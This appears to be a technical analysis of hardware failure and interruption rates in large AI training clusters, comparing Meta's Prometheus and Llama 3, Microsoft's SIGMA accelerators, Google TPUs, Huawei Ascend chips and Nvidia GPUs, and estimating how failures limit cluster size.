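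| | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, early deployment | about 1,000 | about 190 |
| Prometheus, a year later | about 11 | about 17,500 |
| Muse Wonder training runs | about 4.1 | about 47,000 |
| After further fixes | under 3.6 | over 54,000 |
| Meta's target | 2 | about 100,000 |
| Llama 3, unexpected stops only | 3.8 | 50,700 |
| Llama 3, all stops | 4.2 | 45,600 |

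At the starting rate of 1,000 interruptions a day, a single job on 8,000 GPUs would have stopped every 86 seconds, well before it could restart, so the interruptions probably came from many smaller jobs. A job on 72 GPUs would have run for nearly three hours between interruptions.

The rate of 11 a day implies 17,500 GPU-hours, not the 47,000 reported for Muse Wonder, and ServerNews doesn't explain the difference. Meta's two targets, 2 a day and 100,000 GPU-hours, agree with each other, so the units aren't the problem, and the two figures can't describe the same jobs over the same period. The 11 might cover every job on the cluster, including those on newly installed hardware, while Muse Wonder ran on machines that Meta had already tested and repaired. It might also date from before the Muse Wonder runs.

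The safest measure of the first year's improvement is the fall from 1,000 a day to 11, a drop of 99%, or about 90-fold. The rise from 190 GPU-hours to 47,000 would be a 245-fold improvement, but the two figures may not measure the same thing.

### Seventy-two GPUs in one unit

Each server in Llama 3's cluster joined eight GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Prometheus uses NVLink to join 72 GPUs into a unit, which takes up two racks in the first generation of its hardware and one in the next.

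The fast links make tensor parallelism practical across many GPUs. This method splits every layer of the model, so each GPU holds a slice of the layer's parameters and computes part of the result. The GPUs add their parts together before starting the next layer. If one GPU fails, a slice of every layer is missing and the whole group has to stop.

A larger group therefore turns the same number of broken chips into a larger loss. If a fraction f of GPUs is out of service and each group has n GPUs, the share of groups with at least one broken GPU is

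1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 0.1% of GPUs are broken, 0.8% of eight-GPU groups contain a broken GPU, compared with 7% of 72-GPU groups. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Nvidia, simulated a cluster of 32,000 GPUs with the failure rate from Llama 3's training and repairs that took three to five days. More than 0.1% of the cluster's GPUs were broken 81% of the time.

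Developers accept this because larger groups of GPUs are faster. In the same paper's simulation of a 480-billion-parameter model on 32,000 GPUs, moving from groups of eight GPUs to groups of 32 raised throughput per GPU by 28%.

The new units also have more parts that can go wrong:

- **Links.** Each unit has 5,184 signal connections, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. ServerNews puts the number at more than 600,000, which would correspond to about 116 units, or roughly 8,300 GPUs, if both count the same kind of connection. Eight-GPU servers had fewer and shorter ones. A slight loss of signal quality makes a link stop and re-establish itself repeatedly.
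- **Memory.** The GPUs have 192 or 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory each, compared with 80 on Llama 3's H100s. Memory was already a common cause of failure on the older chips, and Arfeen and colleagues expected the extra memory and cables to raise failure rates.
- **Power.** When a job starts or ends, tens of thousands of GPUs change their power draw at once, which can overload the supply equipment. The Llama 3 run already caused swings of tens of megawatts, as Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures* notes.

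These faults are easy to misdiagnose. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, Vashishtha (2026) writes from his experience as a release engineer that a poor cable can look like a software hang and a dip in power can look like a failing chip.

### What brought the rate down

Meta now monitors the links continuously and stress-tests whole racks before they enter service. It also fixes firmware, the software built into the chips, network cards and other parts. Changes made after the Muse Wonder runs, including firmware fixes, raised the average time between interruptions by about 15%, to more than 54,000 GPU-hours.

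A firmware fix can take weeks to reach a whole cluster. On the fleet where Vashishtha works, which isn't Meta's, each release first runs for a few days on test machines. Engineers install and remove it 20 times over four days to make sure they can undo it. The release then goes out region by region over two weeks. One rollout stopped automatically after six days because too many machines had restarted badly. Those machines had been stuck before the update reached them, but resolving this and finishing the rollout took another nine days.

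Fixes can also cause new problems. In one of Vashishtha's examples, new firmware lowered each chip's power limit to keep the rack within its budget. Every test of the individual parts passed, but training steps took 5% longer, and going back to the old version took three days.

Meta limits the harm from each failure in two other ways. In every 72-GPU unit, 64 GPUs are in use and eight are spares, so a replacement is available immediately. When a fault affects one copy of the model, Meta isolates that copy while the others repeat the step and continue. If a run has 50 copies, losing one for ten minutes wastes as much GPU time as stopping the whole run for 12 seconds.

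ServerNews lists the reserves among the reasons that interruptions fell by 99%, but it also reports that the job still stops when a GPU fails and that the reserves only shorten the stop. The reserves therefore can't explain much of the fall, and better links, firmware and testing are more likely causes. A drop this large also suggests that most of the early interruptions came from faults that engineers could fix or screen out, not from chips wearing out at an unavoidable rate.

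### Does the 85% goodput include the reserves?

Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85% for Muse Wonder's pretraining and above 90% for its reinforcement learning. Eight idle GPUs out of 72 are 11.1% of the cluster, so it matters whether those figures count them as lost.

If they do, the working GPUs spent at least 96% of their time on useful training (85% ÷ 88.9%). If they don't, the working GPUs spent 85% of their time on it, and the cluster as a whole only about 76%.

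Meta's reported goodput of more than 90% for reinforcement learning supports the second reading. With eight of every 72 GPUs always idle, goodput that counted them as lost capacity could not exceed 88.9%. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the reinforcement learning runs may have used a different layout. Generating attempts at a task can run on smaller, independent groups of GPUs, which have less need for reserves.

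The length of each stop also suggests that a 15% loss is more plausible than a 4% loss, though this depends on a guess about the size of the job. If pretraining used about 65,000 working GPUs, a cluster size Meta has used in its planning, then at 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption it would have stopped every 43 minutes. A 15% loss would be six and a half minutes per interruption, and a 4% loss would be less than two. Meta's planning figures allow seven minutes just to detect a fault and restart. The argument is weaker if the job was smaller, or if Meta often used the method that stops only one copy of the model.

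The 85% figure therefore probably excludes the reserves, while Llama 3's figure of more than 90% came from a cluster without this arrangement. Comparing the two directly would understate how much more capacity Meta now gives up to failures.

### Why Meta keeps eight GPUs idle

Quirk and colleagues at Meta compared several ways of keeping hardware in reserve, using a probability model of a cluster with 73,728 GPUs in 1,024 units, each with 36 trays of two GPUs. In the model, each tray fails on average once every 20,000 hours, each unit has a fault that stops the whole unit once every 10,000 hours, and repairs take a day. These failure rates imply a failure about every 38,000 GPU-hours, somewhat worse than Muse Wonder's rate.

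About 0.12% of trays are then awaiting repair at any moment, so about 4% of units have at least one broken tray. If a unit needs all 72 of its GPUs, one broken tray takes it out of service, and Meta would need to hold 8.6% of its units in reserve, or 22 in every 256, to cover days when more units fail than usual. Spare capacity inside each unit can absorb the tray failures, which cuts the reserve of whole units to 1.4%.

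Quirk and colleagues then multiply the size of the cluster by the share of GPU time spent on training and by two gains in speed:

output = cluster size × share of time × gain from extra power × gain from larger groups

The power gain comes from idle GPUs, which leave part of the unit's power budget unused. Giving that power to the other 64 GPUs makes them 3.4% faster. The layout Meta chose has an output of 73,728 × 0.685 × 1.034 × 1.17, equivalent to about 61,100 GPUs working full time in groups of 16.

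| GPUs working together | Reserves beside them | Whole spare groups | GPU time spent on training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0 | 8.6% | 68.8% | 59,821 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.4% | 68.5% | 61,134 |
| 36 | 0 | 4.7% | 68.0% | 56,110 |
| 18 | 0 | 2.6% | 66.4% | 49,912 |

Here idle reserves do count as lost time, which is one reason the share is so far below 85%. Most of the rest of the gap comes from frequent failures on a very large job.

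Small groups need the fewest spares but still rank last because they train more slowly. Of the two 72-GPU layouts, the one with eight reserves is only 2% better, and without the power gain it would be slightly worse. The choice also depends on repair time, since fast repairs make reserves inside the unit less useful. Quirk and colleagues checked the model against a simulation and found a difference of less than 1% in the share of time. But the simulation used the same assumptions, so this confirms the mathematics but not the assumed failure rates.

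Eight reserves are far more than the model's failure rate requires, since a single spare tray would be enough 99.9% of the time. The likely reason for eight is that the parts of a typical model divide evenly among 64 GPUs. The simulated model in Arfeen and colleagues' paper has 128 attention heads, which are independent calculations within a layer. With 64 GPUs, each takes two heads. With 70, some would still take two, and those with only one would have to wait for them.

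*AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of cluster reliability, models a pool of spare servers that run other jobs until the training run needs them. The training run must then wait for those jobs to free the servers, a delay that can badly stall a large run, according to *ReCycle* (2024).

### Running with uneven groups

A group that has lost a GPU could also keep running without it. Arfeen and colleagues call this nonuniform tensor parallelism. If two GPUs fail in a group of 32, the software divides each layer among the remaining 30, so each GPU holds a slightly larger slice.

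That group now works more slowly, so the other copies of the model would have to wait for it at the end of each step. To prevent this, the software gives it less text. In Arfeen and colleagues' simulation, each healthy copy processes eight text samples per step, while a copy reduced to groups of 30 processes seven and finishes at almost the same time. With 15% more power, the reduced copy can process all eight. A copy reduced to groups of 28 can process six, or eight with 30% more power.

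The copies also need to average their gradients, which is harder when one has cut its layers into 30 slices and the others into 32. The healthy copies therefore rearrange their gradients into 30 slices first. They do this while other calculations are running, so it slows them by less than 1%.

Arfeen and colleagues simulated 32,000 GPUs with up to about 0.4% broken. They also calculated how many spare 32-GPU units a run would need to avoid ever pausing, assuming Llama 3's failure rate and five days for each hardware repair.

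| Response to a broken GPU | Largest loss of throughput | Spare units needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the whole copy of the model | 12% | 90 |
| Continue with uneven groups | 3% | 16 |
| Uneven groups with extra power | under 1% | 0 |

Dropping a copy looks much worse in the simulation than at Meta because a simulated copy stays out for the days a repair takes. Meta has reserves ready, so a copy should return within minutes.

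On these figures, uneven groups would reduce output much less than permanent reserves do. Meta's eight idle GPUs reduce output by about 8% even after the power gain, whether or not anything is broken. Uneven groups lose speed only after a failure. The failure still interrupts the job, which has to restart from a checkpoint with the new arrangement.

There is also much less evidence for uneven groups. Arfeen and colleagues tested a working version on only 16 GPUs and used a simulator for large clusters. NVIDIA calls the method experimental and has added it to the developer version of its training software. The best results need racks that can supply and cool GPUs at up to 30% above their normal power. Tensor parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models less well, so NVIDIA is working on a separate version for them. Meta's arrangement wastes more capacity, but Meta has used it to train a model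 near the frontier.

### Compared with Llama 3

Per GPU, Muse Wonder's interruption rate is about the same as Llama 3's. Its 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption fall between Llama 3's figures for all stops and for unexpected ones, and small differences in counting could easily change the order. If the 47,000 includes the hours of idle reserves, the figure for working GPUs alone is about 42,000. Faults that stop only one copy of the model may also not count as interruptions, whereas in 2024 nearly any such fault stopped the job.

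Even at the old failure rate, a run on the new GPUs has fewer interruptions for the same amount of computation. Each GPU has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so the run needs fewer GPU-hours.

But at the same interruption rate per GPU, a bigger job stops more often. With four times as many GPUs as Llama 3 used, a job at Muse Wonder's rate would stop about every 43 minutes, versus about every three hours for Llama 3. Meta had also already reached one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours on older hardware, in a later job on eight-GPU servers. Prometheus has not matched that rate, even after a year of fixes.

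## Failure rates of TPUs, Ascend chips and other specialised accelerators

Google and Huawei designed their TPUs and Ascend chips for neural networks from the start, while Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics chips. The published figures don't show that these specialised chips fail more often than GPUs. Google's TPU v4 machines fail about as rarely as Meta's GPU servers. Hardware from any manufacturer fails much more often when it is new than once it is established, and immature software causes many of the problems with new hardware.

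### A cluster of new, unnamed chips

*SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research report, describes a cluster of up to 2,144 "early-life" accelerators, meaning chips whose software is still immature and whose faults are poorly documented. The report doesn't name the chip or its maker, so it is evidence about new hardware in general but can't show whether one design is more reliable than another.

The cluster started with just over 1,600 accelerators and an average of 5.52 disruptions a day, or about one every 7,000 accelerator-hours. That is about seven times Llama 3's rate per chip, although Meta's Prometheus cluster started out far worse. Jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators ran for a median of 2.67 hours before failing, then took 2.5 hours on average to restart. If failures are random, that median implies a mean of 3.9 hours, so a large job would have been down about 40% of the time.

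Many jobs failed in their first 5 to 20 minutes, while still loading data or a checkpoint. This suggests that some machines were already faulty when the scheduler assigned them. Microsoft therefore began testing every machine before a job could use it.

It also automated the search for faults. Like ByteDance's ByteRobust, the software looks for a machine that behaves differently from the rest. If the fault is unfamiliar, AI agents suggest a cause and write code to check it against the machines' measurements. The system then isolates the suspect machine and checks whether the job recovers. It creates a rule for detecting each new kind of fault in future.

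| 2025 | March | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run before a failure | 24 hours | 37 hours | 26 hours | 56 hours | 80 hours |
| Average time to restart a job | 2.5 hours | 22 minutes | 45 minutes | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Hardware failures handled automatically | 43% | 88% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Accelerator time available | 86% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Accelerator time in use | 12% | 85% | 86% | 95% | 94% |

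*SIGMA* describes the last row as a 7.9-fold improvement in effective utilization. Most of that gain has little to do with reliability, because in March the accelerators were available 86% of the time but in use only 12%. The measure also appears to count any time when an accelerator isn't idle, including time spent repeating work after a crash, so it is looser than Meta's effective training time.

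The longest run says little about a typical one, but it allows a rough estimate. If failures are random, the longest of n runs lasts on average

average run × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

July's longest run lasted about 80 hours, which is what a month of 39 runs averaging 19 hours each would be expected to produce. On 2,048 accelerators, a 19-hour average is about 39,000 accelerator-hours per failure, not far from Llama 3's 50,700. The estimate assumes that one large job ran all month. It also depends on a single run, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 29,000 to 65,000.

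### Time lost to software and training settings

Microsoft also lists three cases in which training went wrong without a hardware failure:

| Cause | Time to diagnose | Training lost |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the software for attention, which relates tokens to one another | 4 days | 0.03 days |
| Poor choice of activation ratio and weight decay, two training settings | 11 days | 0.4 days |
| Poor choice of starting values for some parameters | 14 days | 15 days |

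Nearly all of this lost time came from choices about the model that could have caused trouble on any hardware, and none of it came from a broken chip. But new hardware makes such problems harder to diagnose, because engineers can't assume that the arithmetic is right. Microsoft found four kinds of numerical error in the new platform's software, including one in matrix multiplication.

To catch these errors early, Microsoft ran each part of the model on both the new chips and an established platform. After ten training steps, it compared the results using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. It investigated anything below 0.99, and the parameters of one attention module scored 0.16.

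Microsoft also found a warning sign for runs that would later collapse. In successful mixture-of-experts models, the average size of the expert parameters generally grows from the first layer to the last, but in a failing model the middle layers had unusually small values. This pattern was visible at step 6,000, and the model collapsed at step 30,000.

With these checks in place, Microsoft trained a model with 200 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, on 2,048 accelerators. *SIGMA* reports one stability incident in 75 days, but this counts only problems with the model's learning, not hardware failures. If no uninterrupted stretch lasted much longer than July's record of 80 hours, the job must have stopped at least 20 times.

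Low utilization slowed this run far more than failures did. Over 12 weeks, changes to the software and the model's layout raised peak utilization from about 10% to 21%, half of Llama 3's. A ten-minute restart every 19 hours takes up less than 1% of the time. Some machines with healthy chips were slow because their operating systems were clearing out old data, or because Python was pausing to free memory at different times on different machines. Fixing both problems raised average speed from 85% to 98% of the peak.

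### How often TPUs fail

Google has published failure rates for TPU v4, which it has used since 2020. Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues (2024), in *Resiliency at Scale*, report that on an average day 0.08% of a supercomputer's machines fail, along with 0.005% of the cables between chips and 0.04% of the optical switches. Each machine has four TPUs, so the rate per chip is

4 chips × 24 hours ÷ 0.0008 = 120,000 chip-hours per machine failure

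A full TPU v4 supercomputer has 4,096 chips in 1,024 machines, so one of its machines fails about every 29 hours.

The closest figure for Llama 3 is about one fault in GPUs or other server parts every 73,000 GPU-hours. By that measure, TPU v4 is about 1.6 times as reliable per chip. But an H100 has 3.6 times the peak speed, so at equal utilization a TPU v4 cluster would have about twice as many machine failures for the same amount of computation. The comparison is rough because Google's rates are averages for an established fleet, while Meta's come from 54 days of one run.

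### Routing around a fault with mirrors

Google arranges TPUs in cubes of 64 chips, with one cube per rack. Electrical cables connect the chips inside a cube, and optical fibres connect the cube to 48 switches. Each switch contains tiny mirrors that tilt within milliseconds to send light from one fibre into another. Software can therefore join any set of cubes into one network, even if they aren't next to each other.

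When a machine fails during training, recovery works like this:

1. Monitoring software reports the fault, and the scheduler stops the job.
2. The scheduler chooses a healthy cube to replace the one with the fault.
3. The mirrors turn to connect the new cube to the others.
4. The job tests its hardware and resumes from the latest checkpoint.

The job still stops, but it doesn't have to wait for a repair. The switches also make it much easier to find enough working chips. Suppose each machine is available 99% of the time and a job needs 1,024 chips, or 256 machines. A fixed block of 256 machines is entirely healthy 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁶). A cube needs only 16 working machines, so it is healthy 85% of the time. On average, 54 of the 64 cubes are usable, enough for three such jobs. *TPU v4* (2023), Google's paper on the chip, concludes that without the switches each machine would have to be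 available 99.9% of the time.

A broken switch is more serious because all the cubes use it. The software then routes data around the missing links, which slowed the workloads Google tested by 0.5% to 8.6%. The one large language model among them slowed by 2.6%.

Zu and colleagues put whole-system availability at 99.98%. This describes whether jobs can access the cubes, so it isn't comparable to Llama 3's effective training time of more than 90%. Google's goodput figures are closer to that measure. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) gives 97% for Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several pods of 8,960 newer TPUs in more than one data centre. A larger run should have more failures, so the lower figure doesn't mean the newer chips are less reliable.

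### Spare cubes and self-testing chips

A pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs, introduced in 2025, has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes. It can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and still have 16 spare cubes. These make up 11% of the pod, the same share as the eight spare GPUs in each of Meta's 72-GPU units. But Google's spare cubes can replace any other cube in the pod, and they can run smaller jobs until a large job needs them.

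*Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) states that at least 130 of the 144 cubes are fully healthy for 95% of the month. If cubes fail independently, each can be out of service about 6.5% of the time. Each cube has 64 chips, so faults in only about 0.1% of chips at any moment are enough to cause that much downtime.

The same model implies that at least 127 cubes should be healthy 99% of the time, but Google gives 125. Faults that affect several cubes at once could explain the difference, or Google may have chosen a cautious number.

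Availability depends on how long repairs take as well as how often chips fail, so the failure rate can't be calculated from availability alone. Ironwood has one fault per 24,000 chip-hours if each fault keeps a cube out of service for a day, or one per 120,000 if repairs take five days.

Ironwood also has built-in checks for silent data corruption. One circuit runs test patterns through the unit that multiplies matrices. Another repeats a random sample of other calculations when the hardware would otherwise be idle, so the check doesn't slow training. According to Jouppi and colleagues, this second check has found defective chips that every other test had missed.

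### Training on with fewer chips

Google's software also supports elastic training, which lets a job recover from a failure without restarting completely. In an ordinary job, every machine runs its own copy of the training program, and all the copies exit when one machine becomes unavailable. With Google's Pathways software, a single program on a separate machine controls all the TPUs. If a TPU machine fails, this program receives an error and can respond to it.

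When a slice (a group of closely connected chips) is lost, the job can either wait for a replacement and reload the last checkpoint, or reload it immediately on the surviving slices and train more slowly until the missing slice returns. The second option requires each slice to hold a full copy of the model. As when Meta isolates a faulty copy on Prometheus, the job loses only the missing slice's share of the work, plus the time spent reloading and repeating any work.

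Gemini 2.5's training suits this approach because Google used data parallelism across pods, so each pod held at least one full copy of the model. Google's public demonstration was much smaller, using 48 TPUs and the option that waits for a replacement. After a deliberate failure, training resumed in less than two minutes, most of which was spent waiting for the replacement.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

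*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a very large mixture-of-experts model on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. It reports that training was stable and reached 30% utilization. The utilization is higher than Microsoft's 21% but lower than Llama 3's 38–43%, although Llama 3 is a dense model and easier to run efficiently.

*UB-Mesh* (2025), a paper on Huawei's network design, estimates 98.5 hours between network failures, compared with 13.8 hours for a conventional design. The estimate adds up the expected failures of each part:

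8,760 hours in a year ÷ 88.9 failures a year = 98.5 hours

The conventional design would have 633 failures a year, 574 of them in optical cables. Huawei's design needs far fewer optical cables because it uses more short electrical ones. The failure figures are calculated for a planned network, so they don't show how often an Ascend cluster fails in practice.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly had much more trouble with Ascend. Chinese officials had encouraged it to use the chips for its R2 model. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (August 2025) reported that the attempt failed and delayed the release. According to the Financial Times, as summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the company couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia chips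 for training and used Ascend to run finished models.

Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to "persistent Huawei hardware failures", but the problems it lists are unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations of CANN, Huawei's software for programming them. Slow connections are a design weakness and CANN's limitations are a software problem, so only the unstable performance might have come from faulty chips, and software could have caused that too. The reports are good evidence that the platform wasn't ready for DeepSeek's training run, but they provide little information about how often Ascend chips break.

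Engineers have since used Ascend chips successfully for post-training. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) reports that the team used about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to the Shenzhen government. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes fine-tuning a smaller DeepSeek model on 128 of the same chips for 800 steps, with no skipped steps or invalid results.

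These runs are a weak test of reliability. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 128 chips would stop once every 16 days, so a short run would probably finish without a failure. The 800 steps covered at most 840 million tokens, while pretraining runs cover trillions. Feng (2026) notes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training.

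Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that DeepSeek wants to train its next model mainly on Ascend 950 chips. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* quotes a Chinese media estimate that a model with 2 trillion parameters would need 30,000 H100s, about 30,000 Ascend 950s or about 60,000 of the older 910Cs. If each of these chips failed as often as those used to train Llama 3, the 910C cluster would stop every 50 minutes and the other two every 100 minutes.

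### Two generations of Nvidia GPUs

Failure rates can also differ greatly between generations from the same maker. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied 448 A100s and 608 H100s at the University of Illinois over a combined 11.7 million GPU-hours.

The A100s had 14,821 critical errors and the H100s had 1,821. Per GPU-hour, the H100s had a little over half as many. But 60% of the A100 errors and 95% of the H100 errors came from the memory management unit, which also reports an error when a user's program tries to read an invalid address. The totals therefore include many errors caused by software bugs.

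The individual types of error are more informative:

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours observed | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
| Errors in the GPU's control processor | 3,857 | 3 |
| Errors in links between GPUs | 1,922 | 0 |
| GPU-hours per uncorrectable memory error | 283,000 | 89,000 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |

The H100s had far fewer faults in their control processors and links. Cui and colleagues credit newer driver software and a design that packages each GPU with a CPU. Their H100s used this design, so the result may not apply to the servers Meta used for Llama 3.

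Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on the H100s as on the A100s, mostly because each H100 has 2.4 times as much memory. Per gigabyte, errors were only about a third more frequent. The H100s were new and the study covered only 146 days of their use, so the rate may have fallen later.

The operators replaced about one GPU per 2.4 million GPU-hours for the A100s and one per 1.05 million for the H100s. At those rates, less than 1% of the GPUs would need replacing each year. The difference between the generations could easily be chance. If H100s failed as rarely as A100s, there would be about a one-in-five chance of two or more H100 replacements. The GPUs at Illinois were also less heavily used than those in a frontier training run, with average utilization of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s.

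### The rates in one unit

| Hardware | Event | Type of count | Chip-hours per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s at Illinois | GPU replaced | Broken chips | 2,400,000 |
| H100s at Illinois | GPU replaced | Broken chips | 1,050,000 |
| A100s at Illinois | Uncorrectable memory error | Hardware errors | 283,000 |
| H100s at Illinois | Uncorrectable memory error | Hardware errors | 89,000 |
| Google's TPU v4 | Machine failure | Hardware failures | 120,000 |
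| Llama 3's H100s | Fault in a GPU or other server part | Hardware failures | 73,000 |
| Llama 3's H100s | Unexpected stop | Any interruption | 50,700 |
| Meta's Prometheus, Muse Wonder runs | Interruption | Any interruption | 47,000 |
| Microsoft's new accelerators, July 2025 | Job failure (rough estimate) | Any interruption | 39,000 |
| Microsoft's new accelerators, at first | Disruption | Any interruption | 7,000 |
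| Meta's Prometheus, at first | Interruption | Any interruption | 190 |

Llama 3's training stopped about 20 times as often as H100s at Illinois needed replacing, so a typical interruption doesn't mean that a chip has permanently broken. In figures that count all interruptions, the age of the cluster matters more than the type of chip. The rates for Microsoft's accelerators and Meta's new GPUs both started very high, then fell close to Llama 3's.

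Ascend isn't in the table because Huawei's 98.5 hours is a design estimate that covers only the network. Gemini's 93% goodput can't be converted to a failure rate because Jouppi and colleagues don't give the number of interruptions or the average time lost to each. Vasudev and Pichika give the share of healthy Ironwood cubes but not the repair time needed to work out a failure rate.

A fair comparison between chipmakers would need the number of interruptions, the repair times and the number of chips replaced, all for similar jobs. The Illinois study comes closest to providing these, but 74% of its jobs used a single GPU. Google's and Microsoft's figures come from large training clusters but don't include the number of chips replaced.

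## Whether failures cap the size of a training run

The million GPUs Meta plans for Prometheus will all work in lockstep, according to Lee and colleagues. At the cluster's latest interruption rate, a single job using all of them would stop about every 3.2 minutes.

Two analyses disagree about how much hardware failures would limit very large training runs. In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that failures would not limit the size of training runs, even with tens of millions of GPUs. In April 2026, Google researchers simulated ordinary synchronous training on 1.2 million chips and found that it wasted about three quarters of the cluster's capacity. The results differ mainly because Epoch AI left out the time a cluster needs to restart after a failure.

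### The limit of 70 million GPUs

Epoch AI puts the limit at the point where failures come as often as the cluster can save a checkpoint. With one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, that gives

limit = 50,000 hours ÷ time to save a checkpoint

Llama 3 405B's checkpoint takes about 2.5 seconds to write to storage, so failures would limit a training run to about 70 million GPUs. This assumes the model and the storage system stay the same as the cluster grows.

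Saving to GPU memory is faster. In Epoch AI's scheme, each GPU sends its 4-gigabyte part of the checkpoint to four other GPUs. Sending these 16 gigabytes at 50 gigabytes per second takes 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million GPUs. When a GPU breaks, a spare replaces it and reads the saved state from one of the four. ByteDance's ByteRobust already does something similar with the main memory of its machines.

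The method fails if all the GPUs holding a copy break at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates how often this would happen during a run with M copies:

expected losses = (run length ÷ step length) × (GPUs ÷ M) × (chance that a server fails during one step)^M

Epoch AI's example has 1,000 GPUs, a 60-day run, ten-second steps and one failure per server every 8,000 hours. With two copies, the formula gives one loss in 32,000 runs. Epoch AI reports one in 533, which is 60 times too high. On a million GPUs, the formula gives one loss in 32 runs with two copies and one in more than 100 million with three. Four copies are therefore plenty if failures are independent. But a power cut or a fire could destroy all four at once, so a run would still need occasional checkpoints on remote storage.

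Losses become serious well before these limits. By the checkpoint formula, a million GPUs would lose about 16% of their time to saving checkpoints and redoing lost work if checkpoints are kept in storage, and about 6% if they are kept in GPU memory.

### Bigger models on bigger clusters

A developer with 70 million GPUs would train a much larger model than Llama 3, and a larger model has a larger checkpoint. Epoch AI therefore scales the model with the cluster, using the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The training compute for a model with N parameters is then 6 × N × 20N, or 120N².

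Adding GPUs also adds network links to carry the checkpoint. Epoch AI's limit is 9 sextillion GPUs (9 × 10²¹) if total bandwidth grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, or 94 billion if it grows only with the square root of that number.

These two figures contain a mistake. Epoch AI calculates the model's size from the operations a cluster performs in one second instead of over the whole run. For the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3, its formula would give a model with about 260 million parameters. Using the total operations over a 60-day run gives about 590 billion, much closer to the actual 405 billion.

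With that correction, the limits fall to about 1.7 quadrillion and 41 million GPUs. The lower limit is below the 70 million for a fixed model but still about 40 times the planned size of Prometheus. Epoch AI considers proportional growth in bandwidth more realistic, because GPUs can keep their copies on nearby servers. Saving checkpoints is therefore unlikely to limit any cluster that companies are now planning.

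### The time a restart takes

Epoch AI's limits don't include the roughly five minutes it takes to load Llama 3's checkpoint from storage. At 50,000 GPU-hours per failure, a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would have a failure every five minutes, so it would spend as much time loading checkpoints as training.

A simple formula shows the effect. If each GPU runs for an average time T between failures, and each failure stops the whole cluster for a time R, then g GPUs do as much work as

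g ÷ (1 + gR/T)

If each GPU runs for an average time T between failures, and each failure stops the whole cluster for a time R, then a cluster of g GPUs does as much work as g/(1 + gR/T) GPUs that never stop. As g grows, this number approaches T/R but never exceeds it. With T at 50,000 hours and R at five minutes, the limit is equivalent to 600,000 GPUs that never stop, and a cluster of 600,000 GPUs does half that much work.

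Checkpoints in GPU memory would nearly eliminate the loading time, but the cluster would still have to find the fault and reconnect its GPUs. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures, argues that frequent checkpoints in memory make diagnosis the main bottleneck.

Salpekar and colleagues at Meta found that reconnecting the GPUs during a restart took about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, up from 17 seconds with 16,000. The whole restart took up to ten minutes on the larger cluster. They expect a failure every 18 minutes at this scale. If those 18 minutes include a ten-minute restart, eight minutes are left for training, or 44% of the time. If the cluster instead runs for 18 minutes between stops, the share is 64%.

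If restarts keep getting longer as clusters grow, there is a size beyond which adding GPUs slows training down. Suppose the reconnection time grows in proportion to the number of GPUs and the other restart steps always take 400 seconds. At Llama 3's failure rate, output would peak at about 300,000 GPUs, which would do as much work as about 112,000 GPUs running without interruption. This is a rough extrapolation from one cluster, and better software could raise the peak considerably.

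*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a harsher case, with 600,000 H100s, a failure every five minutes and one-hour restarts. With checkpoints alone, the run completed at most a few steps in the time other methods needed to finish. The paper's own method gives each group of GPUs several portions of the training batch, so that other groups can process a failed group's portions. With this method, the run took at least 2.3 times as long as it would have without failures, so the 600,000 GPUs did the work of about 256,000. The one-hour restart is an assumption, and is six times the longest restart Meta measured at 98,000 GPUs.

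### Google's simulation of ordinary training

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates clusters of 150,000 to 2.4 million chips, with each chip interrupted once a year on average. When a chip fails, the whole slice of chips it belongs to drops out and returns after a random delay. A job without elasticity needs a full set of chips to continue. Elasticity, which Google used for Gemini 2.5, lets the job continue on the surviving slices, but every chip has to wait while the software reconfigures the cluster.

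| Chips | Goodput without elasticity | Goodput with elasticity | Equivalent chips with elasticity | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 132,000 | |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 240,000 | 1.82x |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 414,000 | 1.73x |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 696,000 | 1.68x |
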